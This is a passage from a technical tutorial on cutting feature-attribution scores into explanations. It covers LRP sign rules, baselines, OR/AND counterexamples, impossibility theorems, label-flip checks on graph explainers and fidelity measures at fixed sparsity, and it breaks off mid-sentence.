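A feature's sign depends partly on the method that computed it. LRP is really a family of rules, and some of them never produce negative relevance for a positive output. Montavon and colleagues describe a version called the αβ-rule, which splits each neuron's relevance separately among the inputs that excited it and those that inhibited it:

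$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \alpha R_k\, \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+} \;-\; \beta R_k\, \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \beta, \quad \beta \ge 0$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is what input $j$ contributes to neuron $k$ (its activation times its weight), and $z_{jk}^+$ and $z_{jk}^-$ are its positive and negative parts. $R_k$ is the neuron's relevance, and $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the part of it that goes to input $j$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the inhibiting inputs get no relevance. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the exciting inputs share $2R_k$ and the inhibiting inputs share $-R_k$, so the total is still $R_k$.

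Take a neuron with two inputs and no bias, and let its relevance equal its activation. The basic LRP rule gives each input what it contributed:

| Contributions of the two inputs | Basic LRP | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and -1 | +10 and -1 | +18 and -9 | +9 and 0 |
| +10 and -9 | +10 and -9 | +2 and -1 | +1 and 0 |

In the α = 2 column, the negative score is always half the size of the positive one, whether the inhibiting input was weak or nearly as strong as the exciting one. A full network mixes many such splits, so the final proportions vary, but the choice of $\beta$ still largely sets how much negative relevance there is. A value of $t_-$ that works for one rule may therefore be useless for another. With $\beta = 0$ there are no negative scores to cut, so the two-threshold rule reduces to one threshold, although some inputs may still have opposed the prediction.

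Montavon and colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce only positive relevance, which are stable and well understood. They advise adding negative relevance, by changing the hidden layers from α = 1, β = 0 to α = 2, β = 1, when the heatmaps are too diffuse or when the prediction is uncertain, since some inputs may then be evidence against it. The better choice also depends on the network. Including negative relevance worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, but positive-only relevance was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. If neither works well, they suggest trying other rules and choosing the one whose top-ranked features lower the output fastest when removed.

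The sign of a feature's relevance score can also depend on which class the scores explain, and on whether they explain that class's raw output, called a logit, or its probability. Many classifiers compute a logit for each class and then convert the logits into probabilities with a softmax function. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability if it raises other classes' logits more.

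Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. If it adds $r_y$ to the logit of class $y$ and $r_c$ to the logit of each rival $c$, it lowers the probability of $y$ whenever

$$e^{r_y} < \sum_{c \ne y} q_c\, e^{r_c}$$

where $q_c$ is the probability of rival $c$, given that the answer isn't $y$, before the feature is added. Suppose there are two classes with logits of 2 and 1, so that the first has a probability of 0.73. A feature then adds 0.5 to the first logit and 1.5 to the second. The logits are now equal and the probability has fallen to 0.50. A positive-only cut keeps this feature if the scores explain the logit and drops it if they explain the probability.

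The baseline can also reverse a score's sign, since a feature's score in a linear model depends on how far its value is above or below the baseline. Suppose a credit model adds 0.02 to its output for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. Compared with a baseline of zero, income scores +0.8 and supports approval. Compared with an average income of $50,000, it scores -0.2 and opposes approval. Both scores are correct, so an explanation that lists what supported a decision should also include the baseline.

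A feature that already equals its baseline value can't get a positive or a negative score from a comparison with that baseline. The standard example is a black pixel with a black baseline. Tests that substitute the baseline can't detect the problem. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) proves that adding such a feature to the kept set changes neither the insertion score nor the deletion score, however important the feature is.

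### Signed and absolute cuts on real networks

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) compared the two kinds of cut directly in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Basic LRP divides by the sum of a neuron's inputs, so its scores can become huge in both directions when large positive and negative inputs almost cancel. Nyiri and Gibaru's method, R-LRP, addresses this by dividing by the number of inputs instead. According to them, R-LRP scores still add up to a constant multiple of the output, so the scores make more sense with percentage cuts than with a fixed threshold.

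They trained a small network on a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it reached 98% accuracy. For each correctly classified test image, they kept between 1% and 99% of the pixels, set the rest to black, and checked whether the network still recognised the digit. They repeated this for R-LRP and several older LRP rules.

When they ranked pixels by signed score, accuracy soon passed 95% for all the methods, but then dipped at cuts that kept about 20% to 80% of the pixels. With pixels added in this order, an additive two-class model would never lose a label it had recovered, so the dip suggests that the proof doesn't carry over to this network. The network has ten classes, its pixels interact, and the scores may be inaccurate. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

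When Nyiri and Gibaru ranked pixels by the absolute value of their R-LRP scores, the top 5% gave an accuracy above 98% for every digit. They conclude that pixels with negative scores also matter, and note that many lie close to the digit. For the shortest explanations, however, the absolute ranking did worse than the signed one.

Nyiri and Gibaru saw a similar pattern with a larger network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Under signed cuts, R-LRP reached an accuracy of 0.81 with 15% of the inputs, compared with 0.62 for the best of the other methods, and accuracy rose sharply once the cuts kept more than 80% of the inputs. Absolute cuts again did worse when they kept only a small percentage. Their explanation is that opposing inputs lower the output for the predicted animal without affecting the other animal's output in the same way. F has a similar effect in the six-feature example, where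 adding it second flips the label to "no".

If the aim is to preserve the label, these results support absolute cuts for explanations of moderate length and signed cuts for very short ones. They don't show whether outputs are overstated, because accuracy depends only on the labels. The cat and dog tests treated each colour channel as a separate input, but pooling each pixel's three scores before taking the absolute value gave similar results.

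More evidence that negative scores mark informative features comes from ROAR, the test that removes the top-ranked features and retrains the model. Respected attribution methods often score worse than random on ROAR, and Cai and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call the sign issue. Removing features from the highest signed score downwards leaves the strongly negative ones in place, and the retrained model can use them to predict the answer.

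In handwritten digits, for example, the long stroke of a 7 is also evidence for a 1, so it may get a negative score in images of 7s and a positive score in images of 1s. Removing the highest-scoring pixels then deletes the stroke from the 1s but leaves it in the 7s, so a model retrained on the altered images can use the stroke to recognise a 7 more reliably than before.

The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation* (2025) gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small photographs, after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining. The attribution method is integrated gradients.

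| Dataset | 90% removed at random | Highest signed scores removed | Lowest signed scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.62% | 97.02% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.34% | 79.54% | 83.86% |
| STL-10 | 60.19% | 60.66% | 71.99% |

On MNIST, a new network trained on only the 10% of pixels with the lowest signed scores reached 97% accuracy. A threshold that keeps only positive scores would discard those pixels. On STL-10, the lowest-scoring 10% were barely better than random pixels, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the data and the model.

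Removing pixels by magnitude instead should also remove the negative evidence. Cai and colleagues tested this while retraining only the network's final layer. Accuracy on MNIST fell to 11.35%, about the level of guessing, compared with 32.87% for random removal. On STL-10 it was 13.16%, compared with 15.30%. On CIFAR-10 the magnitude ranking did no better than random removal, with accuracies of 19.65% and 19.12%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table, because both the ranking and the retraining changed. They also all come from retrained models, so they are better evidence about the information in the removed pixels than about the original predictions.

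The sign issue can also distort comparisons between methods. The ROAR paper reports that keeping the top features instead of removing them distinguished poorly between methods. Cai and colleagues point out that some of the scores in that comparison were squared or otherwise unsigned. Those methods were in effect tested with an absolute ranking and the others with a signed one.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, use a percentile cut on signed scores that puts weak and negative features in the same group. The bottom $k$% of features form one group and the rest form the other. The coefficient compares the model's performance $P$ after removing each group:

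$$\text{EPC}(k) = \frac{k}{100} \cdot \frac{P(\text{bottom removed}) - P(\text{top removed})}{P(\text{full input})}$$

They then combine the values for all $k$ into one score, which is about 1 if removing the bottom group never lowers performance and removing the top group always eliminates it.

Some of their scores were well above 1. Integrated gradients scored 1.77 on a small MNIST network with an accuracy of only 53%. Oliva and Lago-Fernández explain that removing features which support competing classes can help a weak model. By the formula, a score of 1.77 means that the network recognised at least about 93% of the digits from the kept pixels, in an average over the cuts that gives shorter explanations more weight. Keeping the features that supported a wrong prediction would be unlikely to correct it, so the relevance scores probably measured support for the correct digit, even though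 the paper defines positive relevance as support for the current prediction.

That large gain in accuracy is a poor result for fidelity, because accuracy can only rise if some predictions change, and each change is a label flip. If the network classified a 4 as a 9, the features that the explanation keeps should still produce a 9.

The same study shows what happens when the signs are wrong. LIME's coefficients estimate how the output would change if a feature's value increased, which differs from how much the feature contributed. If income is below average, its standardised value is negative, so a positive coefficient means that income lowered the output. On a table of bank loans, LIME's raw coefficients scored -0.21, and multiplying each one by the feature's value raised the score to 0.57. On MNIST, the same correction raised the score from -0.50 to 0.39.

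The baseline value had an even larger effect. On the MobileNet network, integrated gradients scored 0.06 when Oliva and Lago-Fernández replaced removed pixels with a constant, and 0.80 when they blurred them. They attribute the low score to the artificial edges that scattered constant pixels create. So with a constant baseline, even removing pixels from the bottom group can damage a prediction for reasons unrelated to their relevance.

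In their film-review experiment, they recorded which words integrated gradients placed among the five highest or five lowest signed scores in each review. Words such as "excellent" and "wonderful" were usually near the top, while "worst", "waste" and "boring" were usually at the very bottom. The paper lists the last three among the "least relevant words", but a reader asking what decided a review's classification would want to see them. An absolute-value cut could keep them and drop the neutral words in the middle, which no percentile cut on signed scores can do.

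## How a cut can drop inputs the model needs

A threshold classifies features as needed or not needed for the model's prediction, using only their relevance scores. It can make two kinds of error. A *false drop* removes a feature the model needed, which can change the output. A *false keep* leaves in a feature the model didn't need, which makes the explanation longer and wrongly presents that feature as a reason for the prediction.

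Let $N$ be the smallest set of features from which the model still gives its original answer, and $S$ the kept set. False drops lower recall, and false keeps lower precision:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap N|}{|N|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap N|}{|S|}$$

Raising the threshold can only remove features, so it never improves recall.

Which features count as needed depends on what must stay the same after the cut. In the six-feature example, if only the answer must stay the same, $N$ contains only A, because A alone gives an output of +1.0 and the answer "yes". If the output must also stay within 0.05 of its true value of +0.9, only the full set of six features meets the requirement.

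### Scores for groups of features

In the six-feature example, the error of a cut equalled the sum of the dropped scores only because the model was additive, so each feature had the same effect whichever others were present. In other models, the scores of a group of features may not add up to the effect of dropping that group, even if the scores of all the features add up to the effect of dropping them all.

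Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define a property called Sensitivity-n to describe this. Scores have the property if, for every set $D$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in D} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{D^c})$$

where $D^c$ contains the features that stay. They prove that five common methods, including integrated gradients and a version of LRP, satisfy this for every $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves like a linear model.

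A similar limit applies to any set of scores. If the equation held for every possible $D$, the output from any kept set would be the base value plus the kept scores, so the model would be additive. A model with 20 features has more than a million possible kept sets, and 20 scores can't describe the outputs for all of them unless the features act independently.

Ancona and colleagues also measured how far real networks depart from the equation. For each group size, they removed 100 random groups of features from an input and compared the output changes with the summed scores. Scores from removing one feature at a time best predicted the effect of small groups, but the correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated gradients better predicted the joint effect of many features. On film reviews, a very shallow network behaved almost linearly, and every method was accurate for nearly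 all group sizes.

The groups contained at most about 80% of the features. An explanation that keeps 10 words out of 200 drops 95% of them, so it relies on the scores in a range the experiment didn't cover.

### The same scores with opposite consequences

Two small models show why we can't tell from the scores alone which cut is safe. Each has two features, x1 and x2, that are either on (1) or off (0), with off as the baseline. One model computes "x1 OR x2" and the other computes "x1 AND x2".

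| Features on | Output of OR | Output of AND |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 0 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are on, so both models output 1. To compute the Shapley values, we reveal the features in each of the two orders. In the OR model, the feature revealed first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the AND model, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5 in both models.

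If we drop one feature, the output stays at 1 in the OR model but falls to 0 in the AND model. Judging by the scores, we would expect it to fall to 0.5 in both, because the scores, their total and the base value are identical for the two models. Integrated gradients also gives every feature a score of 0.5 if we write OR as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and AND as $x_1x_2$.

Any rule that uses only the scores makes the same cut for both models. A fixed threshold keeps both features or neither. A top-k cut with $k = 1$ gives the shortest correct explanation of the OR model but a wrong explanation of the AND model. Keeping both features is safe but includes one more than the OR model needs.

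In the OR model, either feature is enough by itself, so neither is individually needed, and there are two smallest sufficient sets, {x1} and {x2}. Dropping x1 is an error only if the cut also drops x2.

### Removing one feature at a time

Some methods score a feature by removing it while all the others stay in place. INSITE, which bases its threshold on a change in the prediction, and IMEX, which bases its threshold on the mean score, both do this. Each feature gets a score of 1 in the AND model but 0 in the OR model, where the other feature keeps the output at 1. Any positive threshold then drops both OR features, and the output falls to 0.

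Each zero accurately measures the effect of removing one feature alone. The mistake is to drop both features at once. Likewise, both sentences get low scores in the film review that states its verdict twice, so a cut can remove the verdict altogether.

Ancona and colleagues show a related effect by covering parts of a photograph with grey patches. The scores were concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large, probably because a small patch leaves enough of the subject visible for the network to recognise it.

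Rescoring after each removal prevents the error in the OR model. Once x1 has been removed, removing x2 changes the output from 1 to 0, so x2 now gets a score of 1 and stays. This takes more computation, because every removal requires a new round of scoring.

### Many small scores

Suppose twenty features each have a score of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1. Every one of them falls below the threshold, so the cut removes 1.0 of evidence in total. How much damage smaller cuts do depends on how the features combine. An additive model, an OR of all twenty features and an AND of all twenty can each give these same Shapley values:

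| Features dropped | Additive output | OR output | AND output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| one | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| ten | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| all twenty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the additive case, the scores are completely accurate, but a cut can still drop inputs the model needs. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its output is above 0, and has a base value of -0.8, one feature worth +0.3 and twenty worth +0.05 each. Its output is +0.5. A threshold of 0.1 keeps only the strongest feature, so the output falls to -0.5 and the answer changes to "no". Dropping just one of the weak features would have lowered the output only to +0.45, and the answer would have stayed "yes".

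Cutting at half the largest score or at 1.2 times the mean also drops features the model needs. The rule that keeps 90% of the total magnitude avoids this, but only by keeping 19 of the 21 features. If the weak features belong together, as the words of a paragraph might, their scores can be added into a single score of 1.0, which is well above the threshold.

### What scores can reveal about a model

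The OR and AND models are artificial, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, across a very wide range of models, those with the same scores can behave differently.

They consider someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a short distance from its current value. The person might ask whether the output changes at all. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. Both are worst cases over all the models in question. The main theorem is that

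$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Guessing at random, without looking at the model, already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP. *Complete* means the base value and the scores add up to the output. *Linear* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

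A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the baseline value be 0 and the actual value 1, and consider three models whose output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value:

- The output rises to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat.
- The output stays at 0 until the halfway point and then rises to 1.
- The output rises to 2 by the halfway point and then falls back to 1.

Completeness requires the feature's score to be $1 - 0 = 1$ in all three models, but near the feature's actual value, the output is flat in one model, rises in another and falls in the third. Bilodeau and colleagues can give the feature any score, including zero, by changing a model's behaviour far from the input while keeping the model's behaviour near the input the same. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

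The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the person is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and extra knowledge about the data or the training could make the scores more informative.

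This matters for thresholds because people often treat a low score as proof that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Without further assumptions, this inference is not guaranteed to be better than a guess.

The theorem concerns small changes near the input, whereas a cut moves a feature all the way to its baseline value, so the theorem doesn't show that every cut is unreliable. In the three models above, the score of 1 is exactly how much the output falls when the baseline value replaces the feature. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution in interpreting low scores, while the OR and AND models show directly how a cut can fail.

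It is also a worst-case result, and a trained network might not be the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output changed unusually strongly. They then tried to predict this from the magnitude of the feature's score, using 40 thresholds.

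SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. These experiments test fairly directly how well a threshold separates important features from unimportant ones. However, they define importance by the effect of small changes to single features, and a single pixel seldom matters much.

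The alternative they propose is to query the model. If the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, then $n$ random evaluations within a distance $\delta$ of the input never raise a false alarm, and they detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ with a probability of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For one feature, with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations detect the change 92% of the time. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 evaluations to reach a detection rate above 90%, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the group.

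### The error over all possible cuts

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how well any set of scores could predict the effect of every possible cut. For a dropped set $D$, they define the deletion error as the gap between the actual change in output and the dropped scores:

$$\text{DelErr}(D) = \Big|\, f(x) - f(x_{D^c}) - \sum_{i \in D} R_i \,\Big|$$

The insertion error does the same for features added to an empty input:

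$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Big|\, f(x_S) - f(x_\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} R_i \,\Big|$$

Here $x_\emptyset$ is the input with every feature at its baseline value of zero. You et al. sum each error over all $2^K$ subsets of the features and use linear programming to find the lowest total any scores could achieve.

For an AND of $K$ features, all of them on, the lowest total deletion error closely follows an exponential curve:

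$$e^{0.665K - 1.171} - 1.03$$

At $K = 20$ the total is about 185,000, so no choice of scores can pass every deletion test.

That total covers all 1,048,576 subsets of the twenty features, so the average error is about 0.18 on an output that is either 0 or 1. Each extra feature multiplies the total by about 1.94 but doubles the number of subsets, so the average error falls slowly as $K$ grows. A score of 0.1 for every feature reaches the minimum, although those scores add up to 2 instead of 1. The Shapley values of 0.05 have an average error of about 0.5.

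Insertion error, by contrast, can be close to zero even when an explanation contains no information. For the same AND model, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total insertion error of only 1, because the model outputs 0 until the last feature is inserted. To get an error that grows with the number of features, You and colleagues use a sum of two AND terms that share some features. For 18 features, their fitted curve gives a total error of about 139, or about 0.0005 for each of the 262,144 subsets. The average is this small because most subsets leave both terms incomplete and the output at 0.

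The evidence for exponential growth comes from calculations with up to 20 features. *Sum-of-Parts Models*, the original preprint by You, Qu and colleagues, stated the growth as a theorem for that range only. The 2025 conference version states the lower bounds as theorems and the exponential growth as a conjecture.

Neither bound gives the error of a particular cut. A threshold keeps the features that score above it, so lowering it step by step produces at most $K + 1$ kept sets for one input, and the error on those sets could be far above or below the average. The calculations also use simple formulas instead of trained networks.

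You et al. show that scoring groups of features can remove the error completely. In the two-feature AND model, we can give the pair a score of 1 that counts only when both features are present. In the OR model, each feature gets 1 and the pair gets -1, so having both still adds up to 1. Unlike the Shapley values, these scores distinguish the two models. A model that is a sum of $m$ such terms needs at most $m$ groups, but the right groups are much harder to find in a large network than in a formula.

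### Label flips in graph explanations

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) reports an early measurement of how often a cut changes a model's answer. The test used BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with 80 five-node "houses" attached to a network of 300 nodes, plus some random edges. The model has to decide whether a node is the top, a shoulder or a bottom corner of a house, or not part of one.

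The explainers give each edge near the node a score, and a cut then leaves a small subgraph. Himmelhuber and colleagues ran the model on these subgraphs and counted the label flips:

| Explainer | Share of labels that flipped |
|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 19% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 39% |
| PGExplainer | 18% |

With six edges kept, GNNExplainer's flip rate on top nodes was 66%. An overall flip rate of 19% can therefore include a group for which most explanations fail.

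CF-GNNExplainer has the highest rate, but it has a different purpose. It looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, and those edges may not be enough to produce the prediction by themselves. In the AND model, removing x1 changes the answer, but x1 alone isn't enough to make it 1.

Himmelhuber and colleagues also measured recall, taking the edges of the house as the correct explanation. They first kept six edges because the house has six, though they criticise this choice because it uses knowledge of the answer. They then kept 20. They don't report precision, but we can calculate it from recall. Precision equals recall when the explanation has six edges, and recall times 6/20 when it has 20. The same calculation works for Tree-Cycles, a second dataset, where the correct explanation is a ring of six edges.

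| Node type | Recall, 6 edges | Recall, 20 edges | Precision, 6 edges | Precision, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Shoulder | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Bottom | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Ring (Tree-Cycles) | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

For top nodes, the longer explanation contains on average two more edges of the house and twelve more edges outside it. A reader looking for the house would find nearly all of it, along with more than twice as many irrelevant edges.

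Recall is measured against a list of correct edges that covers the whole house, but the model may not need all of them. For shoulder nodes, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that smaller shapes, such as the triangle or the square within the house, usually led to the right answer too. Some of the missing edges may therefore not be false drops. The label flips are better evidence of harm because they depend on the model's own behaviour. The paper doesn't give a flip rate for 20 edges, so it's unclear how many flips the extra edges would have prevented.

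### Why graphs are hard to cut

A cut can drop inputs the model needs partly because many graph explainers never test the model on the explanation the reader sees. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the explainer searches for a soft mask that preserves the prediction, then turns it into a hard mask. Suppose the model gives the right answer when two edges have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 changes these weights to 1 and 0, but the explainer never tests the model on that input.

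A cut can also break a graph into pieces. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) says that a model trained on connected graphs may do poorly on the fragments left when only the highest-scoring edges are kept. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reports the same weakness when it cuts the masks of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to a fixed number of edges, and that this lowers the two explainers' results relative to methods that search only for connected subgraphs.

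An edge can matter even if its message is zero, because some graph networks average the messages a node receives from its neighbours. If three neighbours send 3, 0 and 0, the average is 1, but deleting the two edges that carry zeros raises it to 3. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting edges from blocking their messages while leaving the edges in place, which would keep the average at 1.

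The study used integrated gradients to rank edges for each kind of removal, then tested both rankings under both kinds. For models that average or otherwise reweight messages, it reports 11 combinations of dataset and model. In nine of them, each ranking produced the larger fall in output under the kind of removal it was built for. In models that add up the messages, the two kinds of removal gave the same results, as the study's theory predicts. The study removed the top-ranked edges instead of testing the kept set alone, so it doesn't show how often a cut would flip the label.

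Keeping more edges doesn't always help. In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) measured the share of graphs that kept their label as they added edges in descending order of score. The share sometimes fell as explanations grew, because the effect of an edge depends on which edges are already there. The explainers' performance also varied by dataset, and one that did exceptionally well on MUTAG, a set of molecules, did poorly on two other datasets.

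### Checking every explanation for a label flip

As a remedy, Himmelhuber and colleagues propose running the model on the kept features and, if the label changes, moving on to the next best explanation. One way to do this is to add the highest-scoring dropped feature and test again. The search always ends, because the full input gives the original label.

This check can identify which inputs the model needs when the scores alone can't. In the AND model, keeping only x1 gives the wrong answer, so the check adds x2, while in the OR model x1 is enough and the check stops there. The check also detects when the model's answer flips because the cut dropped opposing features or kept too many of them.

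Testing each candidate takes one run of the model. If a cut starts with 10 pixels out of 10,000, the search can take up to 9,990 more runs. For an additive model with two classes, once adding features in signed order recovers the label, adding more doesn't change it, so we can repeatedly halve the range and finish in about 14 runs. In other models, the label can flip back and forth, and halving the range may miss the shortest explanation. A handful of extra runs still takes little compute compared with computing the scores. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues averaged over 500 subsets of features and 100 background samples for SHAP on tabular data.

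The check only ensures that the label stays the same. In the example with twenty weak features, it starts with the strong feature and adds weak ones until the output rises above 0, which takes eleven. The output is then +0.05, while the true output is +0.5. The choice of which eleven to show is also arbitrary. Requiring the output to stay within a set distance of the original would prevent such a large error with the same amount of computation per candidate, though it would usually lengthen the explanation.

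The check can also pass an explanation that keeps no features. The six-feature model outputs "no" when it is given no features, so dropping all of them preserves the label of any input the model labels "no".

A flip in the model's prediction doesn't always mean the cut dropped something the model needed. The model may be reacting to an unusual input, such as a fragment of a graph, and the check will then add features unnecessarily. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) tests explanations within a sample of randomly edited graphs to reduce this problem. If the check used 50 such graphs for each candidate, it would need 50 times as many runs, and someone would have to decide how many of the 50 predictions may flip before the explanation fails.

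## Measuring fidelity at a given sparsity

Checking whether the label flips gives a yes or no for one explanation. To compare thresholds or attribution methods, we need to know how much the model's behaviour changes when it receives only part of the input, and how many features each explanation kept.

### Label agreement and change in probability

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure changes in the probability of the predicted class. Researchers who work on graphs use a parallel pair of measures, fidelity minus and fidelity plus, which can be defined by labels alone. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, compute them over $n$ test inputs:

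$$\text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_{i,S}) = y_i] \Big)$$

$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_{i,S^c}) = y_i] \Big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the label the model predicts, $y_i$ is the correct label, $x_{i,S}$ is input $i$ with only its kept set, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

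| What the model sees | Change in probability | Change in label agreement | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kept set | $f(x) - f(x_S)$, sufficiency | Fidelity minus | Near zero |
| Everything except the kept set | $f(x) - f(x_{S^c})$, comprehensiveness | Fidelity plus | High |

Suppose the six-feature model's output is in log-odds, so its output of +0.9 means a 0.71 probability of "yes". With only A and B, the probability rises to 0.90, and without them it falls to 0.09. The sufficiency of this cut is therefore -0.19 and its comprehensiveness is 0.62. In the label version of fidelity, if "yes" is correct, the cut adds 1 to the sum for fidelity plus and 0 to the sum for fidelity minus, so fidelity minus doesn't reflect the overstated confidence with only A and B.

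Because these formulas use the correct label, they partly measure accuracy. If a cut turns one right answer into a wrong one and one wrong answer into a right one, the two changes cancel and fidelity minus is zero, although both predictions changed. If we replace $y_i$ with the model's original prediction, fidelity minus becomes the share of predictions that change, which is what Himmelhuber and colleagues counted on graphs. That version is better for judging explanations of the model, including its mistakes.

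The probability version of sufficiency can be negative. Keeping A, B, C and D raises the probability to 0.96 and gives a sufficiency of -0.25. Papers usually treat lower sufficiency as better, so this cut would rank above the full input, which scores 0. Positive and negative values can also cancel in an average over many inputs. Taking the absolute value solves both problems. One of the eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare adds noise to the features outside the kept set and records the absolute change.

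### From one cut to a curve

Each of these measures describes a cut at one sparsity. To build a curve, we rank the features, cut the explanation at a series of sparsity levels, and run the model on what remains each time. We then plot the change in output against sparsity, and often average the curve into a single number. DeYoung and colleagues average over cuts that keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Zheng and colleagues take the area under the curve over 19 levels from 5% to 95%.

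The average can hide large differences at the one threshold a reader will see. Here are invented sufficiency values for two methods at DeYoung and colleagues' five levels:

| Share kept | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Average of the five | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The averages are equal, but Method 2 is much better when a reader sees 1% of the words, and Method 1 is better at 10%. The tie also depends on using a plain average, which gives short explanations most of the weight because four of the five levels keep 20% or less. If we instead take the average height of the curve between 1% and 50%, Method 1 scores 0.09 and Method 2 scores 0.20.

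Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap in real data. They took an explanation, made five noisier copies of it, and checked whether each fidelity measure ranked the six versions by their noise. On PAM, a dataset of body-sensor recordings, fidelity minus ranked them perfectly when averaged over the whole curve, with a rank correlation of 1.00. At individual sparsity levels, the correlation averaged only 0.74. A method's position in an averaged ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well it does at a particular threshold. Publishing the whole curve and marking the threshold that readers will get is more useful.

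### Why comparisons need equal sparsity

An explanation that keeps every feature has a perfect sufficiency of zero, because the model receives the original input. It also tends to have high comprehensiveness, because removing the kept features removes everything. Neither measure penalises length, so a method can improve on both by keeping more features. If two methods keep different numbers of features at the same threshold, we can't tell whether the better result comes from better relevance scores or from a longer explanation.

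Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness designed to avoid hard cuts. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its relevance score $s_i$, scaled to between 0 and 1, while Soft-NC removes each word with that probability. Both zero out the removed words and measure how far the model's distribution over next words moves. Higher is better for both measures.

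In Soft-NS, the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives high scores to everything shows the model more of the text. In Soft-NC, the same method removes more of it. These are some of the results for film reviews, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
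| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores came second of the eight methods tested, ahead of every established method. The top method, Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, also kept many words. The bias was less clear for Soft-NC, where random scores got 0.005 and DeepLIFT got 0.006.

To correct it, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, which they choose so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

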